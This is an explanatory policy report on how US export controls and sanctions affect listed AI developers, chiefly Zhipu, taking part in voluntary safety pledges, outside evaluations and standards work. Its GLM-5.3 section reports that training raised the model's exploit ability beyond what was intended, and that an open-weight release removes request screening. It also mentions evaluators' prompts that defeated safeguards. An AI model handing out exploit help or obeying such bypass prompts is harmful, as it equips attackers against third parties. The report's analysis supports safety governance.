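# Can sanctioned or export-controlled AI developers take part in global safety regimes?

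## What blacklists and chip controls forbid, and what safety regimes ask for

Governments, companies and standards organisations have set up safety regimes to make advanced AI safer. Developers sign public pledges, outside bodies test models for dangerous abilities, and technical committees write standards. US trade restrictions target some of the developers that these regimes would need to cover. Zhipu, a Beijing company that releases the GLM models, and Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip group, are on the US Commerce Department's Entity List, which means nobody may send them items covered by US export rules without a licence. Sber, Russia's largest bank and the developer of GigaChat, is on the US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (the SDN List), with whom US persons may have almost no dealings. G42, an AI group in the United Arab Emirates, depends on US licences for its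 advanced chips.

Whether these firms can take part depends a good deal on whether they are sending or receiving. Export rules restrict what goes to a listed firm and mostly don't restrict what comes from it. Signed pledges, downloadable models and safety reports all come from the developer, so the legal difficulty starts when someone wants to send the firm something in return.

### The Entity List

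The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about organisations that might divert goods to weapons programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), a firm can be listed even if it has never handled an American product. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviews additions and removals, but political concerns can delay a listing. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of widely used open models, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

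Once a firm is listed, anyone who wants to send it an item covered by its entry must first get a licence from BIS, which usually reviews applications under a presumption of denial. Most of the exceptions that let exporters skip a licence in other trade are unavailable. Some entries cover only certain products, but many cover every item "subject to the EAR", meaning any item covered by the Export Administration Regulations, the US rules on exporting civilian and dual-use goods, software and technology.

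*Technology Definitions*, a reference sheet from the Pentagon's Defense Technology Security Administration, gives the legal definition of technology as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance or repair of an item, in any form, including speech. An email to Beijing can therefore be an export, and so can a conversation in California, because the rules treat the release of technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. BIS gives the example of an engineer from a listed company who visits the United States. The engineer may buy ordinary goods there, but anyone who shows the engineer controlled source code may need a licence.

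BIS says a US company can still deal with a listed firm, but that every such transaction carries a red flag, its term for a warning sign that calls for extra checks. BIS has no jurisdiction over imports, and a listing does not prohibit purchases from the firm. The EAR do not bar a bank transfer to the firm unless the transfer has some connection with an unlawful export. The list does not stop a listed developer from signing a document, attending a meeting or handing over its own test results.

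### Subsidiaries and the suspended affiliates rule

As of December 2026, an Entity List entry covers only the company it names, not its legally separate subsidiaries, sister companies or parent. But if an affiliate acts as a front for the listed firm, those who help it are likely to break the law. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule to extend Entity List restrictions to any foreign company owned 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly, by one or more listed firms. It suspended the rule for one year on 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

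The short extension matches a Chinese one. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry extended relief for American firms on its control list by two months and attributed the decision to the latest round of trade talks. Anyone planning to work with an unlisted subsidiary of a listed developer, as a host for evaluators or as a committee member, faces the risk that the rule could return within weeks.

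BIS has also given two different answers about listed companies' foreign offices. Its general FAQs treat branches as part of the listed company by definition. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* quotes guidance in which the bureau wrote that, before the affiliates rule, a listed Chinese firm's sales office in Malaysia was generally not subject to the licence requirement. An evaluator dealing with a listed lab's office in Singapore would be unwise to rely on the second answer. The same guidance treats a significant minority stake held by a listed firm as a red flag.

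The Commerce Department still lists single subsidiaries. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), on 24 November 2026 it listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, over suspected diversion of AI chips. Restrictions on a subsidiary do not apply to its parent unless the entry also covers the parent.

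### The SDN List and the Pentagon's list

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control runs the SDN List, and its restrictions go much further. US persons must freeze any property of a listed party that comes into their possession, and they may not give that party funds, goods or services or accept any from it. The restrictions also extend automatically to companies at least half owned by SDN-listed parties, which is roughly what the suspended Commerce rule would do for the Entity List. BIS requires its own licences for some parties on the SDN List, and if a firm is on both lists, BIS still requires an application even when the Treasury has authorised the deal.

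People often confuse both with the Pentagon's list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States. *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reported that the Defense Department added Alibaba, the carmaker BYD and others to the list in June 2026. Since that month, the department may not contract with a listed company, and from June 2027 it may not buy that company's products through others. Being listed does not by itself create an export licence requirement or freeze assets. The companies worry more about the indirect effects. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reported that Alibaba and Baidu reject the description and that Chinese technology firms fear damage to their reputations and tougher sanctions later.

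In October 2026, Farrell (2026) reported an order against the use of DeepSeek's products in government, in *Trump administration orders ban on DeepSeek in federal agencies*. The headline can mislead, because the order restricts the government as a user and does not put DeepSeek on the Entity List or the SDN List.

### Chip controls

Chip controls restrict advanced AI processors by performance and destination, whether or not the buyer is on a list. BIS has expanded them in stages since October 2022. The preamble to the current version, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), describes the existing requirement as covering any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Chinese lab on no list therefore has much the same access to chips as Zhipu.

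The new version took effect on 19 November 2026 and extends the controls to rented computing. An exporter now needs a licence for chips it knows will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies significant computing power to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already supply that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS also made assertions about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were lawful, and the firm calls those assertions contestable.

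The rule adds licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China, and restores them for older country groups that include the United Arab Emirates. It also removes a control on model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. The government never enforced that control, which dated from January 2025 and applied only to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that it would not have covered open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run.

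None of this restricts discussing safety or signing commitments, but evaluators could still breach export controls through the hardware they use. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring, BIS guidance treats three named Huawei chips as probably subject to the EAR, because Huawei probably made them with US technology, and the resulting controls apply to people of any nationality anywhere. A tester who plans to borrow Huawei servers to run a model on the hardware its developer used would be wise to get legal advice first.

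### What passes between the parties

Pledges require the least exchange between a developer and others. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the voluntary company pledges announced at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a developer promises to assess severe risks and to publish how it will manage them. The developer shares only public text and does not need any technical information that others keep private, though it may receive recognition and invitations in return. Zhipu signed before it was blacklisted, and the later blacklisting did not make its signature unlawful.

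Evaluation access is the access a developer gives an outside tester beyond what the public gets, such as early versions of a model, internal records or time with its staff. The best-known government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In return, the tester normally gives the developer its findings, the prompts that defeated the model's safeguards, and perhaps advice on repairs. Much of the safety benefit comes from this feedback, since the developer can't fix a flaw that only the tester knows about.

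A listed developer that lends an unreleased model to an American tester may run into export controls when the model is returned. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* provides that every item in the United States is subject to the EAR, whatever its origin, unless an exclusion applies. Returning the tester's confidential copy to the listed firm could therefore be an export. Returning a version the tester has modified raises the same problem, and that version also contains American work.

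Delegates to a standards body circulate drafts to all members, propose technical text, comment on one another's proposals and vote. An American engineer may have to explain technical details to a delegate from Huawei to argue for a proposal. The EAR exclude such standards-related activity from their controls when the standard is meant to be published, so a company's listing doesn't prevent most of this work.

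### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a US non-profit downloads the public weights of a model made by a Chinese developer on the Entity List, tests the model, publishes a summary and then wants to send the developer some unpublished findings. Suppose also that the developer's entry covers all items subject to the EAR.

The download brings the weights into the United States and exports nothing, so it needs no licence. The evaluator's copy is also outside the EAR if it counts as published. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines material as published when the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and gives posting on an open website as an example. Weights under a permissive open-source licence easily meet this definition. Weights under a custom licence that forbids redistribution may not, which would matter if the evaluator later passed them to someone abroad.

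Running the weights on the evaluator's own machines exports nothing either, but using the developer's public chat service sends every prompt to a listed company. Ordinary questions are fine, but prompts that contain unpublished engineering or laboratory know-how might be a problem.

Publishing the summary needs no licence. Once it is freely available online, the EAR does not cover it, and the listed developer may read it.

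The private findings are harder to classify. Emailing them to China is an export if they are subject to the EAR, which they can be only if they meet the legal definition of technology. A table of scores, or a statement that the model will help with a dangerous task, describes how the product behaves, and it is hard to see how that is "necessary" for developing it. A diagnosis of why the safeguards fail, together with training examples that would fix them, looks much more like development information, especially since the definition treats technology for a modified design as technology for a new item. But the definition draws no clear line between describing a fault and helping to repair it.

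Even if the findings count as technology, the exclusion for fundamental research may cover them. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or security reasons. Results that the evaluator intends to publish are outside the EAR even before publication. The rules on published information also let an author send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or to researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends to make its contents public.

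The protection ends when the evaluator restricts part of the work, as careful evaluators do with their most sensitive results, such as a working method for defeating safeguards or the details of a model's answer about a pathogen. An evaluator may therefore be free to publish an attack but need a licence to send it privately to the only company able to fix the fault, even though responsible disclosure ordinarily means telling the maker first.

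Contract terms can also disqualify research from the exclusion. A sponsor may review a paper before publication to check that it does not reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied, but if a developer could veto unfavourable results, the work would no longer qualify. BIS has confirmed that a US company can do fundamental research with a listed organisation, though it was answering a question about universities. The regulation's wording is not limited to universities, so the same reasoning should apply to a company's laboratory. BIS also warns that information contributed to a joint project may need a licence even if the results do not.

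If the findings are technology and the evaluator means to keep them confidential, most would probably be classified as EAR99, the residual category for items on no specific control list. EAR99 items can go to most buyers in most countries without a licence. Sending them to a listed developer requires one if the developer's entry covers all items, and the application would usually face a presumption of denial. The evaluator can ask BIS for an advisory opinion before deciding whether to apply.

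A separate control applies to services provided by US persons, whether or not the recipient is on the Entity List. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS (2025) warned that a US person may need a licence for any support that "may assist the training of AI models" for companies headquartered in China, if that person knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The bureau did not mention safety testing. Advice on retraining a model's safeguards does assist training in the plain sense, so whether an evaluator may need a licence to give it depends on what they know about the model's users. The knowledge condition is probably not met for an ordinary commercial chatbot. Evaluators need to take more care with a developer that has military customers, particularly because BIS forbids exporters to deliberately avoid learning inconvenient facts.

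### The same evaluation of an SDN-listed developer

The exclusions above help much less if the developer is on the SDN List, because they apply only to the Commerce Department's rules. The Treasury prohibits both providing services to the developer and receiving services from it, even if no technology is transferred.

US sanctions law exempts information and informational materials. This arguably covers a free download of public weights and a published summary. The exemption is less settled for weights than for a book, because a model is also working software and because an evaluator who accepts special terms or pays for an account is dealing directly with the developer. Testing a copy the evaluator already has sends nothing to anyone. A private report written for the developer has the weakest case for exemption, because the Treasury excludes material that is not fully created when the parties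 make their arrangement, and a bespoke report looks like a service to a blocked party. An evaluator writing one would probably need a Treasury licence, and perhaps one from Commerce as well.

### The same evaluation from Britain

A British evaluator testing a Chinese model in London is largely outside the EAR. Downloading and testing the model involve no export from the United States, and publication has the same effect as before. If the evaluator sends private findings to Beijing, US law applies only if the findings contain American technology or are the direct product of certain US technology or software. Direct-product rules cover some listed firms, including Huawei, but BIS wrote them mainly for chips and equipment, and they seem a poor fit for a report on a model's behaviour.

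For British technology mixed with American technology, the threshold for China is generally 25 per cent of the value. American content counts towards the threshold only if it would need a licence for China on its own, and BIS tells exporters to leave Entity List requirements out of the calculation. An evaluator who relies on the threshold must first file a one-time report with BIS.

A confidential test method that CAISI lends to an evaluator in London, however, remains American technology. Passing it to a listed developer would be a reexport, which needs a licence just as an export does. American citizens on the evaluator's staff also remain subject to the control on support for AI training.

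Complying with the US rules does not excuse anyone from British law. Britain has its own export controls on sensitive technology and on weapons-related uses. It has also frozen Sberbank's assets since April 2022, so moving the work to London helps an evaluator of Zhipu far more than it helps an evaluator of Sber.

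## Zhipu and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) also lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, France's Mistral AI and the Emirati group G42. Peng Zhang, Zhipu's chief executive, said that companies working towards artificial general intelligence had a crucial responsibility to make it safe. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said it was a world first for leading AI companies from so many regions to accept the same commitments.

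The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List eight months after the company joined the commitments. Some of its duties under them fell due after the listing, so its record shows fairly directly how a listing affects a pledge, though it is only one case.

### What the signatories promised

Most of the promises depend on a safety framework that each company writes for itself. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the full text in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, sets the deadline for publishing the framework as the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. In the framework, the company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explains how it chose them, and gives specific examples. It also describes how it will keep its models below the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. In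 the extreme case, signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Other promises apply regardless of what a signatory's framework contains. Signatories agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to have people inside and outside the company test it for dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). They also agreed to report each model's capabilities and limitations publicly and to explain how outsiders help assess the risks. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

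The commitments are voluntary. No clause assigns anyone to check compliance or provides for expelling a signatory. When the governments announced the commitments, Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute, said he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Public judgment is roughly the only form of enforcement, and it works only if companies publish information that people can judge.

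The commitments also leave companies considerable room for interpretation. They cover only "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so a company that trails the leaders can argue that it has nothing to report. Zhipu might have made that argument in 2024 but would struggle to make it now. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site, cites Zhipu's own figures, which put GLM-5.3, its flagship model of August 2026, at the same level as leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

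### The grounds for listing and Zhipu's reply

The Entity List rule in the Federal Register (2025), which took effect on 16 January 2025, names Zhipu and nine related companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. An entry does not automatically apply to a company's subsidiaries, so the Bureau of Industry and Security had to name each company it wanted to cover.

BIS listed all ten entities on the single ground that they advance China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". The rule does not set out the specific facts the government needs to justify a listing, so outsiders can't tell from it whether officials had in mind a particular contract, a research partnership or Zhipu's general importance to Chinese AI.

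Zhipu's entry requires a licence for every item subject to the EAR, and applications face the usual presumption of denial. Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, a newsletter post on the listing, adds that Zhipu received a "Footnote 4" designation, which would extend the requirement to certain foreign-made products of US technology, but Zhipu's entry in the published rule has no such footnote. With the footnote, US law would have covered more of what evaluators outside the United States might send to Beijing.

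The interagency committee that runs the list can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. Zhipu was listed on military grounds, which even a perfect record on model safety would not address. Export law therefore gives Zhipu no incentive to keep its safety commitments.

Zhipu published its reply on 15 January, the day before the rule took effect. Cash's Reuters report, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*, relayed the company's complaint that the decision lacked a factual basis. In the full statement, which Geopolitechs translated, Zhipu also says that it has its own core technology for large models and that the listing will not materially affect its business. It promises to keep taking part in global AI competition while "adhering to the highest safety standards" and to principles including transparency, but does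 not mention the Seoul commitments.

### Zhipu's status after the listing

*Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025), by the regulatory news service MLex, predicted that the listing would affect business confidence as well as cooperation. The listing does not seem to have affected Zhipu's place in the pledge. The UK government updated the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three weeks after the US listing. A second MLex report (2025) describes four additions (Nvidia, the Californian coding company Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI) and no removals. There is no sign that South Korea, the other host, altered Zhipu's status either.

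The hosts had no legal reason to remove Zhipu, because the company receives nothing that needs a licence when it signs a pledge or publishes documents under it. Zhipu signed eight months before its listing, but it could also have signed lawfully the day after.

The listing makes only one part of the pledge harder, outside evaluation, because an American tester may need a licence to send Zhipu confidential technical findings. But the commitments call for outside evaluation only "as appropriate", and they include a company's home government among the suitable evaluators. For Zhipu that is the Chinese government, with which it may also share details that it keeps from the public. A listed Chinese developer could therefore honour every clause without dealing with an American tester. This makes the pledge easy to combine with blacklisting, and it also means that Western governments might learn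 very little from full compliance.

### The missing framework

Zhipu appears to have missed the Paris deadline. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, and Zhipu was not one of them. It is harder to establish whether Zhipu has published one since. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 on safety grounds before releasing it in August 2026, which made the release the obvious occasion to apply a framework. But eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) and DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describe the company's tests and access rules without mentioning a framework or any thresholds.

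MiniMax and 01.AI were also missing from METR's count, though neither was on the Entity List, so the list does not explain Zhipu's absence. Those two had the partial excuse of joining only three days before the summit, but Mistral was missing too, and it had signed in Seoul along with Zhipu. xAI published a draft around the time of the summit and a final version only in August 2025. G42 had published a framework even though it depended on US licences for its chips.

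Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company manages its risks well. The *AI Safety Index* (2025), by the American non-profit Future of Life Institute, compared leading developers using evidence up to November 2025. It found that even the strongest performers lacked concrete safeguards and independent oversight, and that the rest of the industry was far behind on basic transparency.

A developer can also write a framework without signing the commitments. DeepSeek is not a signatory, but *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reported that DeepSeek had published a policy on systemic risk, with stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Zhipu promised this kind of document in 2024.

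### How rarely Chinese developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, has measured transparency across the Chinese industry by looking for a published safety-evaluation result that it could match to each of 857 models. Nine developers released these models between 2021 and 15 September 2026: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun.

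The researchers found safety test results for 31 releases, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which cites a Reuters report. Only nine releases, about 1 per cent, had a result available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result that the researchers could tie to the model.

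The design probably makes the companies' record look somewhat worse than it is. If each release counts once, a minor variant counts as much as a flagship. The count begins three years before the Seoul summit, when developers had made no promise to publish anything. It also measures only disclosure, and companies may have run tests they didn't publish. As reported, the figures include no Western developers, so they can't show that Chinese companies publish less than others do. Even so, nine timely results in more than five years is very few, and users who want to know a model's risks need the results before they start using it.

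The reported totals combine all nine developers and give no separate figure for Zhipu. DeepSeek and Alibaba's parent company were not on the Entity List, yet together they account for at most 31 results across all their releases, so unlisted Chinese developers evidently publish little as well. Zhipu itself was unlisted for the first four years of the period. Listing may have made the company more secretive, but disclosure was already low across the industry.

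The group also includes two signatories, Zhipu and MiniMax. Comparing their disclosure rates with those of the other seven, before and after each signed, would show much more about the pledge than the combined total does.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It built the model by training its predecessor, GLM-5.2, much further on coding and other long tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company deliberately rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and the model's ability to exploit those flaws grew more than its designers had intended. Zhipu measured GLM-5.3 at 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests attacks on hardened software, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0 per cent.

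*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German AI site, described the model card (the technical description that accompanies a release) as remarkably frank. In its section on "Emergent Cyber Capability", Zhipu reported that the model's cyber skills had developed faster than it expected and that the gains were largest in the later stages of an attack. On this point, Zhipu kept the signatories' promise to report a model's capabilities publicly, including dangerous ones.

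Zhipu also held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it finished its safety evaluations and strengthened the model's defences. The public could still use the model through Zhipu's paid service during that time. eWeek reports that the company reserved the most sensitive exploit features for vetted security partners. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had previously cited safety as a reason for delaying the public release of weights. Zhipu published the weights on 28 August.

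#### Who tested it

Zhipu does not seem to have said publicly which partners tested the model during those two weeks. It did name organisations that had worked on red-teaming by the time of the announcement. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) lists Tsinghua and Nankai universities, the security companies Qi An Xin, Venustech, DarkNavy, CyberKunlun and Cloudbreak, and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. Some or all of them may have continued red-teaming during the delay, but nobody has confirmed it.

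All of them are Chinese. The listing may have narrowed Zhipu's choice, because an American security company would have had to consider whether it needed a licence before sending Zhipu confidential technical advice. But as a Chinese developer, Zhipu might well have picked Chinese partners anyway.

Zhipu's published results from this work are mostly about other people's software. The partners and the model found 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 projects, more than 1,000 of them of medium or high severity, and Zhipu reported them to China's national vulnerability databases. This is useful defensive work and shows what the model can do, but it doesn't show how easily a criminal could get the model to attack someone, which is the most important thing to establish in a safety evaluation before an open release.

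#### The licence

Accounts of the licence differ, mainly because Zhipu has used more than one. It released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the material. It used the same licence for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model whose weights it released while apparently still holding back those of GLM-5.3. Zhipu had not yet announced a licence for the main model, and later released its weights under a custom one. Zhipu's *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face, a website where many developers publish models, lists the licence as "glm-5.3", and Cornelißen also notes that it is not MIT.

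The custom licence is still fairly permissive. According to IT之家, it lets users run the model themselves, adapt it and use it commercially, but an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion must undergo a security review before offering GLM-5.3 to others as a service. The review requirement would apply to a large cloud provider but would not stop an attacker who downloads the weights.

The licence condition also creates slight legal uncertainty for foreign evaluators. Because it affects only very large companies selling a service, the weights probably still count as published under the EAR, but there would have been no doubt under the MIT licence.

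#### Did Zhipu keep its promise not to deploy unsafe models?

According to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Zhipu said it had protected GLM-5.3 with systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training that teaches the model to refuse malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring are useful while the model runs on Zhipu's servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run it without them. Only the trained refusals then remain, and further training can weaken those. The open release on 28 August therefore removed much of the protection that Zhipu had advertised two weeks earlier. Writing for Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that Zhipu had released the model without meaningful safeguards.

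OpenAI and Anthropic allow only registered organisations to use their models that are most capable of security exploits, and this restriction has no fixed end date. Zhipu's restriction on the weights ended after two weeks, and the company cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Seoul text makes no separate provision for open-weight releases, even though they are the only form of deployment that a company cannot reverse if its risk assessment is wrong.

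Outsiders can't tell whether the release broke the pledge without knowing Zhipu's thresholds. Signatories promised to deploy a model only if they judged that the remaining risk was below limits they had set in advance. Zhipu does not appear to have published a limit for cyberattacks, if it set one. The company found a worrying capability, paused and then went ahead, but outsiders don't know what result would have made it stop.

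#### Whether the pledge caused the delay

The delay is broadly consistent with the commitments. Zhipu assessed a severe risk before open deployment, involved outsiders and told the public why it was waiting. But in its reported explanations, Zhipu cited the model's cyber capabilities and never mentioned the Seoul commitments, and it had other reasons to be careful that summer.

One was pressure at home. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought Chinese regulation might soon change, as open models such as GLM-5.2 closed the gap with the frontier. That month, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026) reported that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to the country's best open models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, was arguing publicly that AI security comes from openness. A visible two-week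 safety check would have been a sensible way to show officials that a company could release powerful weights responsibly. China's own industry commitments may also have encouraged such a check.

American practice probably also played a part. The newsletter Inferential Gap finds that American AI leaders have heavily shaped Tang's thinking about safety, and that he has alluded to delayed model releases in the United States. Anthropic had restricted its Claude Mythos Preview that April because of the same kind of hacking ability.

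Other Chinese developers have since become more cautious too. According to Ma, MiniMax restricted some capabilities in the public version of its M4 model and planned to provide them separately to a limited set of domestic research institutions. DeepSeek has a new policy on systemic risk. MiniMax signed the Seoul pledge and is not on the Entity List, DeepSeek is neither a signatory nor listed, and Zhipu is both, yet all three became more careful within about four months of one another. Stronger models and closer attention from Beijing explain this better than the pledge, which only two of them had signed.

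## China's safety commitments and the forums that admit or exclude listed firms

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul pledges, but Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that the organisers had approached Chinese companies before the summit. Seven months later, in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the domestic Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The AI Industry Alliance of China, a consortium that takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort, and a think tank under the same ministry announced it.

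At least two of the 17 signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) are now on the Entity List. Huawei had been on it since May 2019, more than five years before it signed. Zhipu must also have signed, because Singer says 16 of the 17 had not made such commitments before, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company that had made them in Seoul. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu the month after it signed. AGORA's summary of the commitments also names Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as signatories, and Singer adds DeepSeek. The Commerce Department has not listed DeepSeek or Alibaba's parent company.

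As with the Seoul pledges, US law was no obstacle to signing, so Huawei could join as freely as DeepSeek.

### How the Chinese text compares with the Seoul pledges

Singer thinks the Seoul pledges directly inspired the Chinese ones because the two texts are so similar, with identical wording in places. The main difference is that the Chinese text lacks Seoul's system of risk thresholds.

| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul pledges |
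|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | No comparable system of red lines | Each company sets thresholds in advance and says what it will do if a model reaches one |
| Testing | Model testing, including red-teaming for severe threats | Red-teaming by people inside and outside the company |
| Organisation | Safety and risk-management teams | Internal roles and accountability for managing risk |
| Transparency | Information for the government and the public | Public reports, with more detail for trusted bodies such as the home government |
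| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises on data protection and the security of critical infrastructure | Narrower promises, chiefly to protect unreleased model weights |
| Open-source releases | A specific promise to take appropriate safety measures | No separate provision |
| Research and use | Research on the risks of large models, and use of models on global problems | Much the same |

The Chinese promises set no thresholds, so a company would find them hard to break. A developer could test a model, find a severe danger, tell the ministry and release the model anyway without clearly breaking them. A Seoul signatory that did the same would at least have to explain how the release fitted the limits it had set. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive to a government that wanted to show support for AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

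The Chinese text is the better of the two on open models. Its promise of "appropriate" measures is vague, but critics of a release such as GLM-5.3 can at least cite it.

Companies may also take the Chinese commitments more seriously than the Seoul ones. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same alliance produced recommendations and an industry pledge that became a basis for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that expects a commitment to become law has a reason to prepare for it, whereas the Seoul signatories risk little beyond criticism if they break theirs. However, a single precedent is weak evidence that the current Chinese commitments will also shape regulation.

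The alliance appears to have expanded the text in July 2025 to cover frontier risks and international cooperation. That would bring it closer to the Seoul commitments, but a promise to prevent frontier risks is much weaker than a published limit.

### Evidence of compliance

There seems to be no public audit of whether the 17 companies have kept their commitments. The best indirect evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese models. Five of the nine developers in that count (Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tencent and Zhipu) had signed the Chinese commitments. The low total suggests that the promise of transparency has produced little public information. It can't show that the companies broke the promise, because a company can also be transparent by reporting to the government, and the count would not include those reports.

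Zhipu's delay of the GLM-5.3 weights and DeepSeek's policy on systemic risk both fit the clause on open-source releases, but neither company is known to have cited the commitments as the reason.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes Chinese work on catastrophic risks from frontier models as still at a very early stage. It presents the commitments as part of a pattern of Chinese developers adapting measures pioneered abroad. A listed developer can easily copy such measures because it needs only the published text.

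### Forums that companies or governments control by choice

A domestic pledge does not put a listed firm in contact with foreign developers or testers. Several international forums could, but the firm can apply to only some of them.

Of these forums, the Frontier Model Forum would be the most valuable to join. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 as a non-profit body for safety work among leading developers, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Applicants must build frontier models and show a commitment to safety. Nationality is not among the published criteria, but the forum is not known to have admitted a Chinese company.

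Export law would not prevent the forum from admitting Zhipu. Zhipu could pay its dues, attend meetings and present its own research. But the main benefit of membership is confidential information about vulnerabilities and threats, which the members agreed in 2025 to share. If an American member sent an unpublished technical finding to the whole group, the copy sent to Zhipu would be an export and might need a licence. The forum would therefore have to run two mailing lists and leave Zhipu off the one used for such findings.

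Members also have commercial reasons to keep Chinese rivals out. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary published on a Chinese technology site, reports that on 8 September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. American developers would be reluctant to describe their systems' weaknesses to companies they suspect of copying those systems. This objection would also apply to unlisted Chinese developers, so Zhipu probably would not be admitted even if it were removed from the Entity List.

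The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also closed by choice, in this case the US government's. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) President Trump signed the accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with American companies on 29 September 2026. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

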